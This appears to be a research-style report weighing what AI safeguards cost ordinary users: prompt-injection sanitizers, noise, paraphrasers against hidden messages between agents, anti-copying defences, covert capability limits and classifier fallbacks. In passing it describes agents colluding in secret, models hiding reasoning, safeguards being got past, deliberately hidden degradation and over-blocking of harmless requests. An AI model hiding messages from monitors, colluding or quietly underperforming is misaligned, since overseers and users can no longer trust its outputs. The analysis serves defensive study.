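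The first three columns of figures show GPT-4o's benign utility, and the last shows how often attacks succeeded. Researchers also used the AgentDojo test set to evaluate isolation. Agent Security Bench tests agents on two-step tasks, and τ-bench consists of longer customer service conversations.

| Test set | No filter | Sanitizer | Both filters | Attack success rate, without and with Sanitizer |
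|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 83.0% | 74.1% | 58.4% | 57.7% → 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 72.8% | 64.3% | not tested | 68.8% → 16.3% |
| τ-bench | 51.7% | 59.1% | not reported | 56.1% → 0% |

On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer stopped every attack by itself, so adding the Minimizer only lowered benign utility by another 16 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the Minimizer often deleted information needed for the task. A developer worried about these attacks would do better to use the Sanitizer alone.

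It is less clear how much the Sanitizer itself reduces performance. The AgentDojo figures have margins of error of more than 5 points either way, so chance could explain part of the 9-point drop. The researchers examined the nine tasks that most consistently got worse and concluded that the Sanitizer had deleted something necessary in only two. In the other seven, they say, the agent had what it needed and made a mistake. But random mistakes should produce gains as well as losses, and the rewritten text might have confused the agent even where nothing was missing. The study also reports that the Sanitizer had no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the two tasks where it reportedly deleted something necessary.

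The measured effect also depends on the baseline. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of AgentDojo's tasks when Debenedetti and colleagues first tested it in 2024. The Sanitizer's 74.1% would look like an improvement over that older figure.

On τ-bench, the Sanitizer raised benign utility by 7 points, possibly because shorter tool results are easier to use. On the same tasks, a detector that flags suspicious results reduced benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%. This suggests that removing the suspicious part of a result does much less harm than rejecting the whole result. The Sanitizer's rewriting takes extra computation, though. On AgentDojo, it roughly halved input tokens but multiplied output tokens, which usually cost more, by 2.7.

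### Faults in the tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also argue that the test sets distort these comparisons. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted instruction overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack will fail. Other tasks are scored too strictly. One asks the agent to send someone a summary, and the attempt counts as a failure if the person receives two messages instead of one. After the researchers fixed such problems, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack with no defence rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

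They found worse faults in Agent Security Bench. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose them, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The tools also return fixed replies whatever the agent asks, and the score depends only on which tools it called, so a model could get full marks by calling every harmless tool in any order. The Sanitizer's 8.6-point loss on this test is therefore almost no evidence that users would get less work done.

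A fourth test set, InjecAgent, doesn't measure completed tasks, so a filter that deleted every tool result would look perfect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend dropping both InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. That leaves AgentDojo, where the Sanitizer apparently did some harm, and τ-bench, where it apparently helped.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Instead of removing information, a developer can make it less exact. The usual way to decide how much noise to add is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal about any one record. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one patient. A randomised method M is differentially private if, for any set of possible answers E:

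Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one patient can make an answer at most 1.65 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about that patient from it. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Many systems use a slightly looser version that adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the upper limit on the answer's probability.

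Suppose the pharmacist asks how many of the hospital's patients had trouble swallowing after an injection of botulinum toxin. One patient can change this count by at most 1, which is called its sensitivity. A standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and is equally likely to push the answer up or down:

scale = sensitivity ÷ ε = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × scale ≈ 2.8

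The noise is the same size whatever the true count is. A standard deviation of 2.8 is 0.28% of a count of 1,000, which hardly anybody would notice, but 28% of a count of 10. If the true count is 2, about 18% of the answers will be negative. The noise therefore mainly reduces accuracy for people who ask about rare diseases, rare side effects or small hospitals.

Agents make this worse because they ask many questions. The privacy losses from their answers add up, so a developer has to set a total privacy budget, as *Private-RAG* (2025) does for a whole series of queries. If the pharmacist's agent needs ten counts and divides a budget of 0.5 equally among them, each count gets ε = 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 28. Better privacy accounting can reduce the noise, but a user who asks many questions will still get less accurate answers than one who asks a single question, or will run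 out of budget.

### Noisy retrieval

Most measurements of how much noise degrades language models' performance come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer the question once for each document, then counts the words in the answers. If a test with added noise shows that some words are clearly more common than the rest, the model receives those words as hints for its final answer. Otherwise it gets no hints and must rely on what it learned in training.

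The method reportedly kept answers useful while giving strong protection. In the question sets examined, most correct answers are only one to four tokens long, so a few words can be enough. The result may not carry over to a pharmacist who asks how to treat a patient's swallowing trouble, because a few common words can't convey a course of treatment.

Noise can even make a model perform worse with retrieval than without it. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) compares two differentially private methods on a collection of company emails, using the old model GPT-2. It reports perplexity, and a lower score means the model predicts text better. GPT-2 scored 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with unprotected retrieval.

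| ε | DPSparseVoteRAG | DP-RP-G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.17 | 5.85 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 5.13 |
| 20 | 2.83 | 2.91 |

With ε = 1 or 5, both methods did worse than having no documents at all, so users would have been better off with retrieval switched off. With ε = 10, the first method kept about four-fifths of the benefit of retrieval. The second got worse when ε rose from 5 to 10, although less noise should have helped, so small differences in this table may not mean much. The researchers' own method scored 2.89, and their attacks recovered nothing from it, but it offers no such guarantee against untried attacks.

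The amount of noise required partly explains these losses. Retrieval systems rank documents by similarity scores between −1 and 1. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) protects these scores by adding noise, then moving any score outside that range to the nearest limit. Because replacing one document can change its score by as much as 2, the paper's formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 10 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Around nine in ten scores would then end up at exactly −1 or 1, and the ranking would be close to random. In *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026), which protects the links between facts in a database, answers also got worse as ε fell from 10 to 0.1.

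Some tasks can't work with differential privacy at any useful setting. Differential privacy makes an answer nearly the same whether or not a particular record exists, but a pharmacist who asks about one patient needs an answer that depends entirely on that patient's record. Li and Xu also consider noise a poor fit for tool calls, because an email address or a date has to be exactly right. Yu and colleagues warn that noise can distort the details an agent needs to operate a screen.

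### Noise against misuse and collusion

All these experiments use noise to protect stored records. None of them tests whether noisy tool results stop agents from helping with an attack or coordinating in secret, so there is no measured trade-off curve for those purposes.

The privacy results can't simply be used to measure how well two agents can coordinate, because ε limits what an answer reveals about a single record. Suppose a developer adds noise to the prices that the hospital's purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent see, to break up a pattern that keeps prices high. The agents might find it harder to notice when one of them departs from the pattern. But if the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 readings of an unchanged price would make it ten times smaller. Agents that deal with each other every week have time to do that, but a hospital buyer who needs one accurate quote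 this afternoon doesn't.

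## What does rewriting or weakening a model's output cost?

Even when a model has all the information it needs and works out a good answer, the user may receive a worse one. A developer may use a paraphraser to reword each reply and disrupt hidden messages between agents. The developer may also shorten the reply, withhold part of it or deliberately lower its quality, mostly to stop competitors from copying the model or to keep the model from helping with work the developer considers dangerous.

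### How a paraphraser works

A paraphraser handles a reply in three steps:

1. The main model writes its full reply.
2. The paraphraser receives the reply, and in some versions the user's question as well, and rewrites it.
3. The user, or the next agent in the chain, receives only the new version.

The developer has to trust the paraphraser not to pass on hidden messages itself. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, argue that it should therefore be too weak to read or preserve them. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote the work of the stronger GPT-4. This means that a weaker model writes the final version of everything the stronger one produces.

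How much harm rewriting does depends on the text. The answer to a sum stays the same however the sentence around it is worded. A reworded quotation is no longer a quotation, and a poem or a contract depends on its exact words. A user who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph is asking for the wording itself. A weaker model that rewrites code may not know whether it can safely swap two commands.

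Roger and Greenblatt expected poetry and editing to suffer, but thought the loss would probably be negligible in programming, planning, maths, medicine and law. Maths was the only one of these they tested. Their optimism about programming is hard to reconcile with their warning that rewriting code can require a deep understanding of the whole program.

### An early test on maths and open-ended questions

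Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing on 254 maths questions and 256 varied instructions, many of them open-ended. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score was the share of comparisons that the tested answer won. Paraphrasing lowered the score very little on the maths questions, but by 8% on the varied instructions.

The 8% drop occurred both when GPT-3.5 rewrote GPT-4's answers and when it rewrote its own. A gap in ability between the two models therefore can't fully explain the drop, and rewriting itself seems to do some damage.

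The maths result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Roger and Greenblatt graded only how good the working looked. A fluent rewrite with one wrong figure might have scored well. They didn't check the final answers, because they thought those were too easy to preserve.

They also estimated that, at October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers would add just 5% to the price. But GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so users would have waited about 50% longer.

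Some text is so hard to paraphrase that Roger and Greenblatt suggest discouraging the main model from writing it. For example, the developer could penalise the model for using any example other than the standard textbook one to illustrate an idea. The output would be easier to paraphrase, but a teacher who wanted a fresh example would get the same one as everyone else. Their experiments don't measure that loss.

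### Light and aggressive rewriting

Anwar and colleagues tested two sets of instructions for a paraphraser. The light instructions were to keep every detail and not shorten the text. The aggressive instructions were to change the formatting, word choice and sentence structure as well, while preserving the meaning. Aggressive rewriting disrupted hidden messages much more than light rewriting, but neither could remove information that was part of the meaning.

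To measure the harm to ordinary outputs, they used 2,000 summaries of loan applications with nothing hidden in them. A second model read each summary and decided whether to accept the application. The data contained deliberate randomness, so even a perfect reading of an applicant's finances would have given the right decision only about 70% of the time.

| Summary | All decisions correct | Correct when the right decision was to accept | Correct when the right decision was to reject |
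|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light rewriting | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive rewriting | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Aggressive rewriting lowered overall accuracy by 3 percentage points. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the original summaries improved on chance by only 19 points, and rewriting removed about a sixth of that improvement. The 3-point loss is barely larger than the margin of error for two separate samples.

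Aggressive rewriting also makes the model more likely to accept applications, and most of this shift doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Out of 1,000 applications that the lender should reject, the model would wrongly accept 410 after aggressive rewriting, compared with 330 before.

Anwar and colleagues blame lost and altered facts. The aggressive paraphraser turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000", and 12 years into a decade and a half. It changed "full-time" to "permanent", which means something else. In one summary it relabelled annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, making them 12 times too high. It also added claims that were not in the original. Applications are often rejected because of specific bad figures, so vaguer summaries made applicants look safer.

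The change in style may also have contributed to the shift, because the model that made the decisions was trained on summaries in their original style. In a different test, Anwar and colleagues found that it accepted applications regardless of the applicant's finances when the summaries came in an unfamiliar style. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2% when it first rewrote them in the style it was trained on. Some of the damage from paraphrasing may therefore come from the new style, even if every fact survives. That would still hurt a business whose software relies on the old style.

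They also compared 600 other summaries, from six sets of 100, with their rewritten versions. A model judged that light rewriting preserved the content in 97% of cases and aggressive rewriting in 84%. The same model did the rewriting, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

Aggressive rewriting changed the average length of these sets by between -10% and +32%. The set that grew most also had the highest share of damaged summaries, at 24%, so its readers had more text to read and were more likely to be misled by it.

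The pharmacist couldn't use a dose given as "more than 100 units". A developer could have a program check that every number, unit and name in the original also appears in the rewrite, and send the original if any are missing. This would protect the pharmacist, but it would also let through any message hidden in an original sent this way.

### Protecting models from being copied

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. It is a cheap way to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Companies object mainly because it lets competitors benefit from their investment. It is also a safety concern because, as Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling*, the student often doesn't inherit the teacher's resistance to misuse.

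A copier's questions can look exactly like anyone else's, so many defences change the output for every user. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, defines the cost to legitimate users as the share of the teacher's own score that a defence removes:

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence ÷ teacher's score without it)

A cost of 0 means that users lose nothing, and a cost of 1 means that the output has become useless.

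Jiang tested nine versions of four defences: paraphrasing, inserting false answers, cutting replies short and removing the reasoning. Most versions barely hindered copying. A student model trained on undefended answers scored 67.8% on a maths test, and one trained on the most aggressively paraphrased answers scored 69.4%. A company that paraphrased its answers to prevent copying would risk the damage that Anwar and colleagues found and gain almost no protection.

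Inserting false answers is an even worse trade-off. Jiang replaced up to 30% of the teacher's replies with plausible wrong ones. The student's maths and programming scores hardly changed, but its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Legitimate users would have received wrong answers at the same rate.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that worked well, and only in maths, where the student's score dropped to 31.4%. It also cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a cost of 0.84. This second drop is surprising, because the defence removes the reasoning only after the teacher has reached its answer, so correct answers should have stayed correct. The program that removes the reasoning may have deleted or garbled some answers too. If so, users would lose much less accuracy with a more careful program.

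### Summaries in place of full reasoning

Commercial developers use a milder version. OpenAI shows users a summary of its reasoning models' working, and Anthropic began doing the same with Claude 4, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The final answer stays the same, so a test of benign utility would show no loss, but users lose the chance to check the answer against the full working or learn from it. A summary might tell the pharmacist that the model "considered interactions with other medicines" without showing that it left one out.

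Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, tried to measure how much a summary leaves out. They compared summaries with their own method, PART, which keeps nearly all of the reasoning but makes it harder for other models to learn from. PART deletes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts each conclusion before the steps that led to it. They found close matches for 91% of the original passages in PART's versions and 18% in the summaries.

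Text matching is a crude measure because a good summary should use fewer and different words. Ding and colleagues therefore also asked people which version was more informative, using 31 questionnaires with four comparisons each. Most people found PART about as informative as the original and clearly preferred it to the summaries. Nobody compared a summary directly with the original, and people judged how informative the text seemed, which may differ from how useful it is.

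PART needs only about 4% more computation, but its protection is modest. It lowered a large student model's score on a hard maths test from 54.2% to 46.9%. It may also remove more information than Ding and colleagues assume. They treat "Wait" as a word with almost no information, but it can mark where the model began rechecking a step, and a careful reader would want to look there.

Summaries can also invent details and obscure important steps, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns. But they are quicker to read, and the full reasoning can be misleading too. Anwar and colleagues cite several studies in which models' reasoning left out considerations that had decided their answers.

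None of these studies tests whether people catch fewer mistakes when they see only a summary of the model's reasoning. An evaluator could test this by giving three groups of pharmacists the same set of answers, some of them wrong. One group would also see the full reasoning, another would see a summary, and the third would see neither. The evaluator would then count how many errors each group found.

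### Withheld probabilities

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Developers used to let customers see these probabilities, but Libon and colleagues report that many have since restricted access to them because they help people copy the model.

Legitimate users can also benefit from seeing a model's probabilities. A hospital's software could send a pharmacist every answer in which the model gave its chosen drug name a probability below 90%. Without the probabilities, the software could ask each question ten times and check how often the answers agreed, but that would cost about ten times as much. Researchers also need the probabilities to calculate loss, which most of the experiments on filtered training data measured. Libon and colleagues don't estimate how much the restriction harms users, so for now the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

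### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can also interfere with the choice of words itself. Ordinarily, a model draws its next token at random, favouring the likely ones. Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, also favours tokens that would be bad for a student to learn from:

score of a token = (log p ÷ τ) + λ × Δ

Here p is the probability the model gives the token. The temperature, τ, controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Δ estimates how much harm the token would do to a student model trained on it, and λ sets how much that harm affects the score. A higher score makes a token more likely to appear, and with λ = 0 the model writes as usual.

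The developer doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in model. It makes a second version of the stand-in, altered slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. A token gets a high Δ if the worse version gives it a higher probability than the normal version does. Both versions must process the text as the main model generates it, which adds computation.

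Raising λ makes the answers worse for both users and copiers, so Savani and colleagues plotted one group's accuracy against the other's on maths questions. With antidistillation sampling, 70% of the answers users received were still correct at the point where training on the teacher's answers left the student worse than before. Raising the temperature, which makes all the output more random, gave the same protection only when users' accuracy fell to 20%.

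Antidistillation sampling is therefore a large improvement on adding plain randomness, which few companies would consider doing to their customers. Compared with no defence, though, it makes the model substantially less accurate for users. Libon and colleagues estimate that it lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and accuracy for users by 20%. They also show that a slightly more resourceful copier can recover part of the student's lost accuracy, so users may be getting worse answers in exchange for less protection than the curve shows.

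Accuracy also understates what users lose. Savani and colleagues published sample replies from a setting where users' accuracy was 70.8%. One reply, to a question about a painter's monthly sales, began by repeating the word "fiber" and stated that its main role was to provide a certain kind of computer message. It then worked out the correct answer, $1,200. Plain randomness, at almost the same accuracy, gave a reply that was readable throughout, though it mixed up some figures before reaching the right answer. A grader who checks only the last line would mark both replies correct, but few people would trust a medical answer that began like the first one.

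In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) consider such losses too large for practical use. They let the teacher model answer normally, then have another model rewrite its reasoning so that student models trained on it learn less. This lowered the students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. Judged by final answers, this is a Pareto improvement over antidistillation sampling.

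Rewriting a model's reasoning may harm people who read it. Ma and colleagues require the rewritten text to make sense and keep its meaning, but they also found that stronger student models were harmed more, apparently because they were better at learning the corrupted patterns. People who study the reasoning to learn how to solve similar problems could learn those patterns too. The worry is greater with the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which tries to make its changes hard to detect. It alters the sentences that matter most to the reasoning, which are the ones that someone checking the answer most needs to rely on.

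### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's original restriction on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development was a deliberate loss of quality that users couldn't see. Anthropic did disclose the policy, in one paragraph of a 319-page document published with the model on June 9, 2026. Willison (2026) preserved the wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It named three possible methods:

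- Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it writes.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or adjusted parameters, which in this case would make the model less effective at the restricted work.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the original text also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

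Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company introduced the restriction because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. The card says the restriction covers work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train the largest models, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

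Critics protested within hours, and Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limit would hamper AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. None of the critics Goldman quotes gave an example of a weakened answer, but they had no way to recognise one.

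By the next day, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the limit visible, and on June 11 it revised the document. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects directly to the model receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

Anthropic gave a practical argument for secrecy, which Willison also reproduced. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and the company can release it sooner. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned Goldman that users might experience more false positives.

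More people may therefore have lost access to Fable 5's best answers after the change than before it. That could still be the better policy, because someone who sees a notice can double-check the answer, try another model or complain. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Anthropic has not published how many harmless requests each version caught, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

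### Losses that users can't report

Suppose an engineer asks a secretly weakened model to speed up a training program, and its suggestions make the program slower. The engineer will probably blame their instructions or the program and may spend an afternoon looking for the fault. If the safeguard flagged a harmless request, the model's developer never hears about the mistake, so complaints can't be used to measure the safeguard's false positive rate.

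Hidden weakening also distorts other people's tests. An evaluator who measures how well a model does AI research would record the weakened result as the model's true ability. Customers might then choose the wrong model, and safety researchers might underestimate how much the unrestricted version could speed up AI development.

The effect on overall results is so small that no ordinary benchmark could detect it. Suppose the weakening affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated, and cuts the success rate on those requests from 80% to 60%. The average success rate would fall by 0.006 percentage points (0.0003 × 20). A test made up entirely of affected tasks would easily reveal the 20-point gap, but only to someone who could also run the unweakened model.

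Users who suspect deliberate weakening may also blame it for ordinary failures, which makes their complaints even less reliable as evidence. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026, developers complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code had made it worse. Libon and colleagues describe two hidden measures against copying, revealed by a leak of Claude Code's source code. One summarised the model's reasoning between tool uses, and the other added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Neither source connects these measures to the complaints, but developers whose tool performed badly could not have ruled them out as the cause.

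A company that secretly weakens answers can still run a paired test itself on a sample of flagged requests, with experts grading the weakened and unweakened answers without knowing which is which. If the company tells users when it limits an answer, outsiders can do part of this work. They can send harmless requests, count the notices, and compare the fallback model's answers with those of other models.

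## What does blocking or rerouting answers cost in real use?

This kind of restriction has more figures from real use than any other, because developers can count blocks and fallbacks in live traffic. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and they mainly show how often a safeguard was triggered. It is harder to measure how much worse off users were afterwards.

### How a classifier screens a conversation

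*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic builds such a safeguard:

1. The developer writes a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model writes example requests and answers of both kinds, and the developer trains the classifiers on them.
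3. An input classifier checks each request before the main model answers.
4. An output classifier scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops there.

Checking an answer token by token lets people read it as the model writes it, but the answer may be cut off partway through. For example, an explanation of how a toxin acts might cross the blocking threshold just before the paragraph on treatment, leaving the reader without that paragraph.

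The classifiers also block attempts to teach the model a cipher or an invented language, regardless of the message, because a coded conversation could hide harmful content. This also affects harmless users, such as a teacher who wants to set a code-breaking puzzle.

### Refusals and fallbacks

After a refusal, the user gets nothing. After a fallback, the user gets the weaker model's answer, so the loss is the gap between the two models on that task:

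average loss = share of requests rerouted × (success rate of the stronger model − success rate of the fallback model)

Suppose the stronger model answers 90% of a pharmacist's questions correctly, the weaker one answers 80% correctly, and the classifier flags 5% of the questions at random. Refusing the flagged questions would lower the pharmacist's success rate by 4.5 percentage points, while rerouting them to the weaker model would lower it by 0.5 points. Anthropic calls this kind of fallback a far better experience than a refusal, and it usually is. But a refusal is better when the weaker model would give a convincing wrong answer to a question the pharmacist would otherwise have looked up.

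Since each mistake costs less with a fallback, a developer can afford to flag more requests. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. They rerouted flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. At launch, Anthropic wrote that "most" requests about biology and chemistry would be rerouted. In August, it said the launch setting had blocked almost all biology queries.

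Even so, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The average is low because few people use the model for biology. A biologist would get a fallback in nearly every session, while a programmer might go weeks without one.

Anthropic knew the broad classifier would frustrate biologists, but said a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much loss a developer should accept.

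Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, and for one of them it wrote code showing how to exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Counts of fallbacks don't include those 19 days.

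Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The added protection may have been small, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. But the classifier also helped Anthropic restore access to the model.

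On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards after rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts for comments and retraining the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic considered Fable 5 not yet usable for professional biology research.

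Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Its report *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a 60% drop in false positives in cybersecurity and predicts about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some requests that the old classifier correctly blocked under its own rules are therefore now allowed.

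The baseline for the 60% cut is also unclear. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which seems to mean the stricter classifier from July. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150 for the same amount of work, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% below the level at Fable 5's launch. In the documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that there are fewer false positives than at that launch, but that the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

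### Why total fallbacks fell by less than 85%

After the August change, total fallbacks reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform. The main text of Anthropic's announcement gives only the 85%, so the other three figures are less certain. They are consistent with it, though, because the 85% covers only fallbacks related to biology, and the three products have different users:

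fall in total fallbacks = fall in biology fallbacks × biology's share of all fallbacks

If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and the other kinds didn't change, biology must have caused about 79% of fallbacks on Claude.ai (0.67 ÷ 0.85), 20% in Claude Code and 8% on the developer platform. This is plausible because people ask a chatbot about their symptoms but rarely ask a programming tool. The August change would have made little difference to most programmers.

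Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it wrote that the safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower claim doesn't show how much changed for harmless requests from professional biologists.

### What the percentages leave out

None of Anthropic's announcements gives a false positive rate. The 5% figure from launch is an average over all users' sessions and includes fallbacks that were justified. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistook it for a false positive rate and then reported far more blocks than that in testing.

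Anthropic's definition of "false positive" also makes the effect on harmless users harder to measure. The Fable 5.1 documentation defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A virologist working on a vaccine is a benign user, but the classifier is supposed to flag virology, so rerouting the virologist to a weaker model doesn't count as a false positive. The number of false positives could fall to zero while every virologist still got the weaker model.

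Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says its cybersecurity safeguards block "a large fraction" of low-risk requests because of this margin, such as searches for flaws that other tools can already find, but it doesn't give a number.

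The announcements also don't report how much quality users lose per fallback. At launch, Anthropic's scientists compared ideas in molecular biology without knowing which model had written them. They preferred ideas from Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, to ideas from Opus models about 80% of the time. This suggests that biologists do lose quality in a fallback, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how much better the ideas were.

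Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, provides better evidence. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. This comparison is close to a paired experiment, and it suggests that the stricter safeguards stop the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could. Anthropic gives no margin of error, so some of the difference may be chance. It also doesn't say how many tasks the classifiers flagged. If they flagged a tenth of the tasks, the success rate on those tasks fell by 51 points, but if they flagged half, it fell by about 10.

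On some tasks, a fallback may not make answers worse. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test, while Fable 5 with its safeguards scored 42.0%. The safeguards may account for part of that gap, because Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. Still, when Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the biology fallback, rerouted users probably got better answers, even if the classifier flagged just as many requests.

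The 85% drop in fallbacks may overstate the reduction in lost quality, because the gap between the models varies by question. The fallbacks removed in August were mostly on everyday questions, which a weaker model can often answer well. The remaining fallbacks are in professional research, where the stronger model is likely to help most. Suppose that out of 100 fallbacks, 85 each lowered the chance of a good answer by 1 percentage point and the other 15 each lowered it by 20. Removing the first 85 would cut fallbacks by 85% but would cut the total loss of quality by only 22%, from 385 points to 300.

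These figures also don't measure interrupted work. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Interrupting an agent after three hours of work does more damage than interrupting it at the first question, but each counts as one fallback.

Interventions per session can also fall because the most affected users stop sending requests, even if the classifier stays the same. A founder whose company routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). To keep such departures from skewing the comparison, a developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same fixed set of requests.

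Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use research, but it hasn't published how much harmful traffic the classifier misses. According to the announcement, the classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and also has a smaller safety margin, so the 85% probably comes partly from better discrimination and partly from a looser setting. Without the miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much comes from each.

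### Constitutional Classifiers: refusals and computing costs

Anthropic's research papers give some of the missing figures, though for narrower safeguards. The first prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version for the same kinds of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals with a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. It was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them.

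The third version blocked chemistry questions much more often than average. Anthropic tested it on 1,000 chemistry-related queries from a public collection of chat logs. The model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. More expert exam questions were more likely to be wrongly blocked, with a false positive rate of 1.5% on the chemistry part of MMLU and 26% on the chemistry part of GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level test.

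The classifier's limited ability causes part of this problem. In Anthropic's tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions while stopping the same share of attacks. A developer could therefore spare some chemists these mistakes by paying for more computation, but all its customers would probably bear the cost.

Better training examples can improve a classifier without making it larger. When Anthropic trained classifiers without the examples based on its list of permitted subjects, they stopped far fewer attacks under the same limits on false positives. So it is plausible that the August rewrite for Fable 5, which described harmless uses in detail, improved the classifier as well as loosening it.

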